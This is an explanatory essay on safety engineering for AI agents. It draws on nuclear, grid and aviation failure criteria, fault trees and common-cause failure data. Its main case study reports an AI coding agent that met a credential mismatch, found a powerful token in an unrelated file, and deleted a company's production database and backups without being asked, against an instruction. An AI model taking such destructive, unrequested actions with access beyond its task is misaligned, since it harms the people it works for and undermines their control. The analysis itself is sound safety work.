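Nuclear regulators give the designer a list of events that could start an accident, such as a burst cooling pipe. Under the single failure criterion, a safety system must work during such an event even if any one component fails. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015) compares how Canada, seven other countries and several international bodies apply the criterion.

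The designer has to assume more than the criterion's name suggests. The pipe has already burst before the component fails, and the system must also cope with any damage that follows from either, and with identifiable failures that nobody can detect. If the online shop followed this criterion and couldn't test its duplicate check, it would have to assume that the check was already broken and then consider one more failure.

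US nuclear regulations, like the aviation rule, treat several failures caused by one occurrence as a single failure. The IAEA's requirements also count a component acting at the wrong time as a failure. They are more lenient about passive components, such as pipes. Basic and Vrbanic report that a designer may leave out a passive component's failure after showing, with high confidence, that it is very unlikely and that the starting event would not affect the component.

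Maintenance raises a further problem, because a pump under repair is as unavailable as a broken one. Finland's regulator therefore uses two versions of the criterion:

- **N+1** means that the system still works if any one component fails.
- **N+2** means that it still works if one component fails while another is out of service for repair or maintenance.

If one pump is enough to cool a reactor, N+1 requires two pumps and N+2 requires three. Finland requires N+2 for the main systems that remove heat from the reactor after an accident, and N+1 for an additional system that works in a different way. A less demanding set of requirements, written by European electricity companies, lets a plant take a component out of service for a limited time without assuming a further failure, if an accident during that time is unlikely enough.

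### Fukushima and design extension conditions

Spare components protect a plant only if they don't all fail from the same cause. Basic and Vrbanic note that a fire, a flood or human intervention could disable a system that meets the single failure criterion.

In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators or the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost their cooling and their cores melted. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running and supplied Units 5 and 6, whose cores did not melt.

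Counting the flood as one failure would not have helped, because the designers had planned for a much lower wave. A rule about how many failures a design must survive therefore also needs a realistic account of what could cause them.

The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) gives guidance on design extension conditions, which are accidents that are more severe than those a plant's main safety systems must control, or that involve additional failures. One example is a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its grid supply and its emergency generators. The idea predates Fukushima, as the United States began requiring plants to plan for a station blackout in 1988.

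Designers choose these combinations using engineering judgement, analysis of specific accidents and estimates of probability. The IAEA recommends considering safety system failures together with events likely to occur during the plant's life and with the more frequent accidents. The designer should look for weaknesses that could make a whole safety system fail, and check whether the reactor core could then melt. If a melt could happen too often, the plant needs separate equipment of a different kind that is unlikely to fail from the same cause.

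This also reduces the number of combinations to consider. A plant with ten safety systems and 30 possible starting events has 300 such combinations, however many parts it contains. The method would miss cases where two parts in different systems are dangerous only if both fail, so designers still need to trace failures in detail for the worst outcomes.

The IAEA allows less cautious calculations for design extension conditions than for ordinary design accidents. For conditions that do not seriously damage the fuel, designers may use realistic estimates instead of pessimistic ones and assign equipment to a lower safety class. They must still show that the design avoids cliff edge effects, in which a slightly worse accident suddenly causes far more damage. The lower standard makes it easier to prepare for many unlikely accidents but leaves smaller margins for error.

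Designers must also assume that the core melts, even after making this very unlikely, and design the containment building to hold the radioactive material. Countries classify very rare starting events differently. Some treat them as design extension conditions even without further failures, while others treat them as design basis accidents and reserve the extended category for multiple failures.

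### Practical elimination

A few accidents could release radioactive material too quickly for measures outside the plant to protect people, or in amounts too large for limited measures to be enough. If a plant has no reasonable way to reduce the consequences of such an accident, the designer must "practically eliminate" it. The IAEA accepts either making the sequence of events physically impossible or showing with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

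One example is serious damage to used fuel in a storage pool. A reactor's containment building is meant to hold in what escapes from a melted core, but a storage pool may not have comparable protection, so the designer has to prevent the damage.

The term "practical elimination" sounds more absolute than it is, since an "extremely unlikely" accident can still happen. The IAEA's design requirements set no figure for how large a release is too large, and countries use different definitions. Under the guide, practical elimination cannot replace measures to limit a severe accident, and a plant still needs emergency plans.

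### Losing one grid element and then another

Electricity grid planners expect some lines, transformers and generators to fail every year. They use N for a grid with every element in service. A grid meets the N-1 criterion if it can lose any one element without overloading the rest. Under N-1-1, it must withstand the loss of a second element after operators have adjusted the grid in response to the first. N-2 is harder to meet because both losses happen before anyone can respond.

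Suppose three lines bring 900 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 500. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 each, so the grid meets N-1. If a second line fails, the last one has to carry all 900. But if the operators start a 400-megawatt power station in the city after the first failure, the lines need to bring in only 500. The last line can carry that, so the grid also meets N-1-1. If the station takes half an hour to start and the second line fails after ten minutes, the last line will be overloaded.

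The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada. Its transmission planning standard, TPL-001, allows more disruption as more elements fail. If one element fails, planners generally may not rely on disconnecting customers other than those it served, but they may if a second line or transformer fails separately. The standard treats two circuits on the same towers as a single event, because one accident can bring down both. Planners must also study more extreme events that the grid does not have to survive. If these would cause failures to spread across the grid, planners must consider ways to make them less likely or less harmful.

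NERC can accept partial failure where the FAA cannot, partly because a grid can disconnect one district to save the rest, while an aircraft has no equivalent during a catastrophic failure. N-1-1 depends on the operators noticing the first loss, so it would not have helped the online shop, where nobody knew for three weeks that the duplicate check was off.

### Sorting an agent's actions

The same reasoning can help a designer decide how much protection an AI agent's actions need. The table below applies it to the online shop, as an illustration and not an existing standard. It sorts actions by reversibility (how easily staff can undo them) and reach (how many people one fault could affect).

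An action does not need to survive any failures if staff can easily undo it and it affects only one customer. An action must survive one failure if it is hard to undo or affects many people, and two if both are true. A wrong request from the model counts as a failure, so an action that must survive one failure needs at least one safeguard that works when the model is wrong.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Failures to survive | One way to achieve this |
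|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | One customer | 0 | Keep a log |
| Archive an account | Yes, for £5 | One customer | 0 | Keep a log and a way to restore the account |
| Refund £40 | Only sometimes | One customer | 1 | Check for duplicates in the payment provider's records |
| Change every price | Mostly, but not sales already made | All customers | 1 | Block unusually large changes |
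| Permanently delete one account | No | One customer | 1 | Wait 30 days before the deletion becomes final |
| Email every customer | No | All customers | 2 | Limit the number of recipients, and have an employee check the message and the list |
| Delete the customer database | No | The whole business | 2 | Give the agent no permission to delete it, and keep a tested backup that the agent cannot reach |

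Safeguards that fail from the same cause count as one. An employee who sees the same out-of-date record as the model adds no protection against a double refund, but a duplicate check that uses a different source does. A double refund then requires two failures, and the shop accepts that risk because it would lose only £40.

Designers should measure reach by everything a fault could affect before someone stops it. An agent that archives accounts one at a time could archive 20,000 overnight, so the whole job belongs in the same category as the price change and must survive one failure. Software outside the model would provide the safeguard by limiting the agent to 20 accounts an hour.

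Withholding permission to delete the database resembles practical elimination, because it aims to make the accident impossible. Someone could still set the permission wrongly, so the shop also needs the backup. But a backup can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an unwanted deletion would get past the permission setting once in 100 years, the backup is unusable 10 per cent of the time, and losing the database for good would cost £500,000. The expected loss averages £500 a year, but it is £5,000 a year while the backup is broken. In the spirit of the FAA's two-failure rule, the shop could ask whether it can add an alarm for failed backups, how dangerous the agent is without a backup, and how long a broken one could go unnoticed.

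The grid planners' approach is useful once a failure is detected. If a monitor finds that the duplicate check is down, the surrounding software can hold all refunds in a queue until staff repair the check. A wrong request from the model would then wait in the queue, and no money would move. This may be cheaper than running a second duplicate check all the time.

The table uses numbers of failures because designers seldom have reliable failure rates for agents. There is some precedent for this in aviation. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also considers the probability of crew errors infeasible to calculate, which is a reason to be wary of precise error rates for an employee who approves an agent's requests.

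Counting failures treats a frequent failure like a rare one. Suppose a model makes a wrong request one time in 200, and an independent check misses one wrong request in ten. The design survives one failure, as the table requires, but one request in 2,000 still causes harm. At 600 requests a day, that is about one harmful action every three days. A shop that finds this in its records needs a better check or a second one, even if the design meets the table's requirement.

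## Tracing and calculating a combination of failures

Once a designer knows which outcomes a system must not produce, someone has to work out which combinations of faults could cause them, and how often. The usual method is fault tree analysis, which starts from the bad outcome and works back to its causes. It works for both designs on paper and past accidents. The loss of a company's database in April 2026 is a good first example because the company and its hosting provider both published accounts of it.

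### How PocketOS lost its database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

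By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch: a password or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage much like a disk. For that it needed a token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production volumes.

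The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway's software deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation, along with the backups, which were stored on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

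Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes from when Cooper got involved (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

Railway then changed its API so that customers can undo a volume deletion for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too and will review how customers create tokens (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The company also told document8n on its support forum that it was separating backups from volumes (*What are best practices for backing up the production data?*).

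### Where the accounts differ

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that the one used for the deletion had the widest access available. Each was partly right. Railway's *Public API Reference*, as of January 2026, lists a token that works in only one environment of one project, but none that permits only one kind of operation, such as managing domains. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if Crane needed the token to manage production domains, it would have had to cover production and might still have allowed the deletion.

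The narrower token was also hard to use. In *API key with restricted scope?*, a forum thread from about two years earlier, pascal described trying to make one work and was advised to use an account-wide token if it didn't. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

The accounts also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they were gone, and *Backups*, a page in Railway's documentation, lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer and that Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters, but he doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from. Either way, PocketOS could not reach a recent copy itself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether it had one.

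Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" to which the customer had granted a token with full permissions. Crane, responding to similar criticism, said that he had not given the agent access and that it had found the token, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site. The two statements are compatible, because somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could read it but had not meant the agent to use it.

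The evidence is weakest on why the agent acted as it did. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken an instruction against destructive commands. The agent wrote this explanation after the event, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor's maker nor Anthropic had commented.

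### Drawing the fault tree

The outcome at the top of a fault tree is called the top event. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's guide to the method, warn that analysts surprisingly often define it incorrectly. At least three top events are possible here: Railway's software deletes the production volume, PocketOS is without recent data for more than a day, or the data is gone for good. The third never happened, and its tree would have to include the loss of Railway's off-site copies. The tree below uses the second because it is closest to what hurt the rental firms.

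Gates connect each event to its causes. The event above an **AND gate** happens only if all the events below it happen. The event above an **OR gate** happens if any event below it happens.

The analyst moves down the tree in small steps, looking each time only for the immediate causes, which makes it harder to miss a branch. If no water comes out of a tap, for example, Stamatelatos and colleagues would first consider whether the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, rather than start with a burst main in the street.

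Here is the PocketOS tree in words, with a letter for each event at the bottom of a branch.

- PocketOS is without recent production data for more than a day. **AND:**
  - Railway's software deletes the production volume. **AND:**
    - Railway's API receives a mistaken but authorised request to delete it. **OR:**
      - The request comes from the agent. **AND:**
        - A credential mismatch blocks the agent's task (M).
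        - The agent decides to delete a volume (D).
        - A token is in a file that the agent can read (F).
        - The token has wide enough powers to delete production volumes (W).
      - The request comes from a person who picks the wrong volume (H).
    - The API deletes volumes immediately, with no confirmation and no way back (I).
  - PocketOS cannot restore a recent copy. **AND:**
    - The volume's backups are unusable. **OR:**
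      - They were on the same volume, so the deletion took them too (S).
      - They were already broken (X).
    - PocketOS has no other recent copy that it can reach (N).

The branch for human error is based on a real case. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss, a Railway customer sent the same API request for the wrong one of two volumes and lost a production database. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer's account of the incident, mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the company's web dashboard.

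### Finding the minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of events that together cause the top event. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* defines a cut set as minimal if removing any one event would mean it was no longer a cut set. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst works down from the top event, adding all the inputs of an AND gate to the same set and splitting the set at an OR gate into one copy for each input. The PocketOS tree has two OR gates with two inputs each, which gives four minimal cut sets.

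| Source of the request | Why the volume's backups are unusable | Minimal cut set |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Erased with the volume | M, D, F, W, I, S, N |
| Agent | Already broken | M, D, F, W, I, X, N |
| Person | Erased with the volume | H, I, S, N |
| Person | Already broken | H, I, X, N |

The first row describes what happened to PocketOS. The third is shorter, with only four events, and doesn't involve AI, so a company that responded by banning coding agents would still be exposed to it.

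I and N appear in every set, so removing either one blocks all four routes. Railway could remove I by delaying deletions, and PocketOS could remove N by keeping a recent copy elsewhere.

Several of the seven events were permanent features of the system rather than bad luck. The API always deleted immediately, the backups were always on the same volume, and PocketOS apparently had no newer copy elsewhere. With I, S and N already in place, one mistaken request was enough, so the number of failures the design could survive was zero.

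### Removing one fault at a time

Another way to check the tree is to take the events that happened, remove each in turn and ask whether the loss still follows.

| Event removed | What would probably have happened |
|---|---|
| M: credential mismatch | The agent finishes its task that day, though another obstacle could lead to the same response later |
| D: decision to delete | The agent stops and reports the mismatch |
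| F: token in a readable file | The agent has no authority to delete anything, unless it finds another token |
| W: wide powers | The API refuses the request |
| I: immediate deletion | PocketOS cancels the deletion within 48 hours |
| S: backups on the same volume | PocketOS restores its latest backup and loses the bookings made since then |
| N: no other recent copy | PocketOS restores the other copy, again losing whatever is newer |

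The loss does not occur in any row, as the definition of a minimal cut set requires. But some of these remedies are much more dependable than others. Correcting the mismatch would have prevented only that Friday's accident. A 48-hour delay works whatever prompted the deletion, if somebody notices in time, and Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes. A confirmation step would remove I only if the agent could not complete the step itself, which is why Crane asks for one that needs an email, a text message or another separate approval.

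Crane counts Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules as two safeguards that failed at once. Both were text in the same model's context, and one bad decision overrode both, so the tree needs only one event, D, to cover them.

### Why the backups were never a second safeguard

Suppose a company expects a mistaken deletion of its database once in 100 years and finds that its backups are unusable on one day in 100. If the two failures are independent, it will lose both the database and the backups once in 10,000 years. But if the deletion also erases the backups, the chance of losing them given a deletion rises from 1 in 100 to 1, and the company will lose both once in 100 years.

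An analyst can catch this mistake with fault tree algebra by giving an event the same name wherever it appears. Let V stand for the deletion of the volume. If V happens, the database and the backups on the same volume are both lost. Losing both therefore requires "V and V", which is just V, so the backups drop out of the calculation.

This works only if the analyst has traced the backups far enough to learn where they are. A fault tree that stopped at "backups fail" would still show two safeguards. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise going deep enough to reveal such dependencies, but they have seen more trees with too much detail than with too little. A valve, for example, can have over 100 parts, and failure data for those parts seldom exists.

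The backups did protect PocketOS against other faults. If a bad software update had overwritten some bookings without deleting the volume, PocketOS could have restored the previous day's data. So Crane overstates his case when he writes that such backups don't protect against any failure that matters.

### Steps in series and safeguards in parallel

A fault tree doesn't require probabilities, but an analyst who has them for the basic events can calculate the probability of the top event. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent events at an AND gate, and can add them at an OR gate to get an approximate result if they are small.

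An agent's task often succeeds only if every step does, an arrangement engineers call a series. If the steps are independent, their success rates multiply, so ten steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time will all succeed in about 60 per cent of runs (0.95¹⁰). For nine runs in ten to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

The 60 per cent figure is calculated as if nobody corrects mistakes. If a check found and repaired half of them, each step would succeed 97.5 per cent of the time and the whole run about 78 per cent. The calculation also treats mistakes as occurring independently of one another. If they all occurred in the same difficult 5 per cent of runs, the other 95 per cent would finish without any. A real agent is likely to fall between these two cases, partly because an error that stays in its context can cause mistakes in later steps.

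Calculations for long chains of events produce discouraging figures. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the result put the agency off such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

Safeguards are in parallel if harm follows only when all of them fail. If they are also independent, their failure rates multiply, so three safeguards that each fail one time in 100 will all fail one time in a million.

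Adding safeguards can also block legitimate work. Stamatelatos and colleagues show this with two valves in one pipe. Water gets through by mistake only if both valves let it pass, but either valve can cut off water that somebody wants. Similarly, if an agent's deletion requests must pass three checks, and each check wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate requests, together they block about 3 per cent.

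### Shared causes and the beta factor

The one-in-a-million figure depends entirely on independence. The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, in which beta (β) is the fraction of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause affecting all of them. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that all three fail is:

βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables all three safeguards, and the second is the probability that three separate failures coincide. With p at 1 in 100 and β at 10 per cent, the first term is 1 in 1,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The three safeguards therefore fail together about 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

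The error from assuming independence grows as the parts become more reliable. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three components each fail one time in 1,000, and 1 per cent of their failures have a common cause. All three fail together 10,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Reducing the shared weakness can therefore help more than adding another safeguard. In the example where β is 10 per cent, adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the result at about one in 1,000, while halving β to 5 per cent would lower it to about one in 2,000.

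The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every safeguard. More elaborate versions allow for causes that defeat only two safeguards out of three. Finding a value for β is harder. Engineers estimate it from records of past failures, and the 10 per cent used here is only an illustration.

### How long a silent failure lasts

An analyst can also calculate how much difference regular tests make to a latent failure, such as a backup that has stopped working.

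Suppose a backup breaks at a constant rate λ of once in 1,000 days, and a test has just shown that it works. The chance that it is still working t days later is e^(−λt), so the chance that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt). If staff test it every T days and repair it at once, the average of this over the interval is:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

A simpler approximation works when λT is small. The chance that the backup has broken then grows almost in a straight line, from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. The average is half that final value, so the backup is broken about λT/2 of the time.

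| Days between tests | Share of time broken, exact formula | Approximation λT/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 90 | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 365 | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The approximation is slightly too high for long intervals, because a backup that has already broken cannot break again.

These results can go into the fault tree. At a hypothetical company in PocketOS's position, agents make a mistaken deletion twice in 100 years and people make one once. The OR gate adds these to give three in 100 years. With no separate copy of the data, every mistaken deletion causes a serious loss, about one every 33 years. If the company keeps a separate copy and tests it yearly, the copy is broken 16.2 per cent of the time, and a serious loss happens about once in 200 years. With monthly testing, a serious loss happens about once in 2,200 years.

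The figure of three deletions in 100 years is a guess, but whatever the true number is, monthly testing reduces the losses to about a tenth of those under yearly testing. The comparison requires the copy to be independent of the deletion, so the token that deletes the database must not be able to delete the copy.

The formula also counts only faults that the test can find. If PocketOS had restored a volume backup every month, every test could have succeeded, since nothing was wrong with the backups while the volume existed. To find the weakness, someone would have had to delete a test volume and try to restore it, or read the warning in Railway's documentation and think about what it meant.

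### Leveson: accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who criticised the Swiss cheese model, objects more generally to methods based on failure. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents also happen when every part works as specified, because the designers did not foresee how the parts would interact. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs and the software both behaved as designed, but the legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software responded by shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

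Much of the PocketOS case fits her argument. The token gave the access an account-wide token is meant to give. Abdelwahab writes that the API's normal contract is to run any request from an authenticated user, and it did so. Even the loss of the backups was documented behavior. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would have found the credential mismatch and the agent's decision, but missed most of the tree.

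Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst:

1. names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them
2. draws who or what controls each process, and what feedback the controllers receive
3. finds control actions that could be unsafe
4. works out why a controller might take them.

An action can be unsafe in four ways. A request to delete a volume, for example, might not come when it is needed, such as when the law requires a company to erase old customer records. It might come while the volume is still in use, as at PocketOS. It might come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as before anyone has checked that a new copy works. Finally, an action might stop too soon or go on too long, as a clean-up job would if it continued into accounts the company wanted to keep.

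The final step of STPA adds the most to the analysis of this case. The analyst assumes that every controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and looks for reasons why that model might be wrong. At least three of these models may have been wrong here.

| Controller | Mistaken assumption | Feedback that could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The volume belonged only to staging | A warning from the API that the volume held production data |
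| Crane | The token could only manage domains | A list of the token's powers when he created it |
| Railway's designers | Anyone who sends a deletion request knows what it will delete | The customer's report of 13 April |

The first row relies on the agent's own explanation, so it is a possible cause to investigate, not an established one. The third is an inference from Abdelwahab's remark that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the API. Railway received the April report, and its employee explained accurately why the data was gone, but eleven days later the API still deleted volumes immediately. A fault tree could include all this, but the method would not prompt the analyst to look at a token-creation page or a support forum.

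One reply to Leveson is that a good fault tree already includes events in which a part works as specified. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a drawbridge that rises because its attendant gives the command at the wrong moment. The bridge has not failed, because it obeyed the command as designed, but its movement is a fault and belongs in the tree. Most of the events in the PocketOS tree are of this kind. However, an analyst working from a list of components and their failure rates could easily leave such events out, so the reply is a stronger defense of the method than of common practice.

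STPA also gives no probabilities. PocketOS could use it to see that it should ask for a separate copy of its data, but not to work out how much better monthly tests are than yearly ones. Leveson considers many probabilities for software and human decisions unjustified, and the guess of three deletions in 100 years shows why. An analyst can use STPA to look for events and a fault tree to combine them, and calculate probabilities only where there are good enough figures.

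STPA also does not guarantee that the analyst will find the dangerous route. Before the accident, a diagram of how PocketOS meant to control its systems would have had no line from the agent to the production volume, because the agent was working in staging. The agent gained that route when it found the token. To include it in the diagram, an analyst would have had to consider what the agent could reach as well as what its task required.

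### Perrow: interactions that nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about analysis of any kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. Such systems are complex, so small failures can interact in ways nobody expects or can understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next so quickly that people have no time to step in. Perrow added that new safeguards can make matters worse because each one brings new interactions.

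Fault trees are open to this criticism because, as Stamatelatos and colleagues say, a tree contains only the faults that its analyst considers realistic. The PocketOS tree was also easy to draw because the accident had already happened. A month earlier, an analyst might not have thought that an agent could react to a mismatched credential by searching unrelated files for a token.

PocketOS's system was tightly coupled, since nobody can step in within nine seconds, but the accident was arguably foreseeable. Railway had stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and in its API reference that account-wide tokens reach everything in the account. Another customer had also just lost a database through the same request. An analyst could have drawn the short route {H, I, S, N} from published information alone. Removing I or N would have blocked that route and also prevented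 the accident with the agent.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made a similar reply in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), arguing that Perrow's theory explains only a small group of accidents and that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations point out that some people run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. Perrow's supporters can answer that a long run without a disaster does not prove that one is impossible. Stamatelatos and colleagues claim that fault trees and related methods have repeatedly revealed weaknesses that experts had missed. That suggests the methods are useful, but it cannot show how many weaknesses remained undetected.

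If Perrow is even partly right, a designer should favour safeguards that do not depend on predicting how an accident will happen. A 48-hour delay loosens the coupling, and both the delay and a separate copy work whether the deletion comes from an agent, a tired employee or a thief with a stolen token. They would do much less against a fault that slowly corrupts the bookings without deleting anything, because the delay would never start and each new backup would copy the damage until somebody noticed it.

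## Checking whether safeguards fail together

PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its database, so the agent's deletion removed both. A designer can look for links like this before an accident by taking safeguards two at a time and asking what both depend on. The table lists seven things that safeguards often share, with examples from the online shop and its refund agent.

| Shared | Question to ask | Example at the shop |
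|---|---|---|
| Design | Do both use the same software, AI model or method? | The duplicate check and its spare run the same code, so both misread the same order number |
| Supplier | Does one company provide both, or something that both need? | Two AI reviewers come from one company, which releases a faulty version of its model |
| Data | Do both rely on the same records or messages? | The agent and the operator both see a day-old order record |
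| Power | Could one power cut or network fault stop both? | The alarm for old records and the daily cap on refunds run on one server |
| Maintenance | Does the same update or procedure affect both? | One update switches off the duplicate check and the alarm that would have reported it |
| Location | Could one event destroy both? | The backup is on the same volume as the database |
| People | Does the same person set up or run both? | An engineer misunderstands the refund policy and builds the mistake into two checks |

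Almost any two safeguards share something, so the designer also has to ask whether a failure in what they share could let harm through. A power cut that stops both duplicate checks does little damage if it also stops the payment service, because no money can leave the shop. An outdated record used by both checks is more dangerous because payments continue.

### What the nuclear records show

A nuclear power station may run for decades without losing all its spare pumps or generators at once, so no single operator learns much about shared causes of failure. Nine countries therefore pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in July, gives the latest figures. The nine countries operate 202 reactors, almost half of the world's total.

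The database contains 2,197 events in which one cause impaired two or more similar components. Every redundant component failed in only 173 of them, so the total greatly overstates how often a plant lost a whole set of equipment. In another 267, at least two components failed but not all. In the remaining 1,757, at most one component failed completely, while others had deteriorated but still worked.

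The table shows how often that happened for some types of equipment. A group-year is one year of records for one group of similar components doing the same job at one plant.

| Equipment | Events in which the whole group failed | Group-years | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators | 36 | 7,259 | 1 in about 200 group-years |
| Centrifugal pumps | 48 | 40,242 | 1 in about 840 |
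| Batteries | 5 | 6,363 | 1 in about 1,270 |
| Circuit breakers | 7 | 26,467 | 1 in about 3,780 |
| All equipment in the database | 173 | 209,430 | 1 in about 1,210 |

At the average rate for diesel generators, a plant that runs one group for 40 years has nearly a one in five chance of losing the whole group at some point. The loss is dangerous only if the plant needs the generators before staff repair them.

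The most striking record is for digital control and measuring equipment, where five of the ten events in only 59 group-years disabled every component in the group. Identical software could produce this pattern. However, ten events are too few for a reliable rate, and the countries intend to use them mainly for qualitative lessons.

The main cause of complete failures was human action in design or operation, not faulty manufacturing. Staff usually follow the same procedure for every component in a group, and often the same people do all the work. If the procedure gives the wrong valve setting, they will set all four valves wrongly. Chatri and colleagues suggest having different people test and maintain the redundant parts. A shop could similarly avoid updating two safeguards on the same day.

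In a closer study of 142 events, staff actions and inadequate procedures accounted for an even larger share, about 77 per cent. However, the analysts had picked those events because they suggested a poor safety culture, so that share does not apply to the whole database. Countries also differ in which minor problems they report. The nuclear rates are of little use for estimating how often an AI agent's safeguards will fail together, but they show that careful operators with expensive spare equipment still lose whole groups of it.

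### A backup that failed on the same flight plan

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, lost its automatic processing of flight plans. NATS said that one flight plan included two different waypoints outside the UK with the same name. According to BTW Media, the code DVL meant Devils Lake in North Dakota, but the software read it as Deauville in France. The software then calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it.

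The software could not process this, so it stopped. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and stopped for the same reason. Its separate hardware, power supply and data feed protected it against a broken server or a power cut, but not against a flaw in the logic that both systems used.

The primary system stopped as programmed, before it could send controllers information that might be unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's summary of the company's final report. The flight plan needed six unusual attributes at once to cause the problem. A single such plan was enough to stop both systems, although a designer might have dismissed the combination as too rare to matter.

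Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* says that the failure affected about 700,000 passengers, 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. NATS says that flights remained safe throughout, so the fail-safe response served its main purpose, but it severely disrupted service. The backup would have been usefully different from the primary if it could have set aside the one flight plan it couldn't interpret for a person to examine and processed the rest.

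Other systems have failed in the same way. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a numerical overflow shut down the backup guidance unit and, moments later, the active one. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had flown more than 8.7 million flights without this problem, so even a record that long did not rule out a shared fault.

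Identical pumps wear out at different times, so a second one is useful. Identical software given identical inputs does the same thing every time.

### Programs written by separate teams

One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer or none only if at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails independently on one in 1,000 inputs, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

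The classic test of this idea is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which they later defended in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more inputs.

The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 700 per million inputs. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Groups of three failed about 40 times per million inputs, roughly 18 times less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 1.5 per million.

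Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and his former students replied that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had not tested their own programs for independence, and that a NASA-led study using a process like theirs had also found dependence. They also pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Counting identical faults therefore doesn't show how often the programs fail together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for the one problem they studied, and they did not reject voting.

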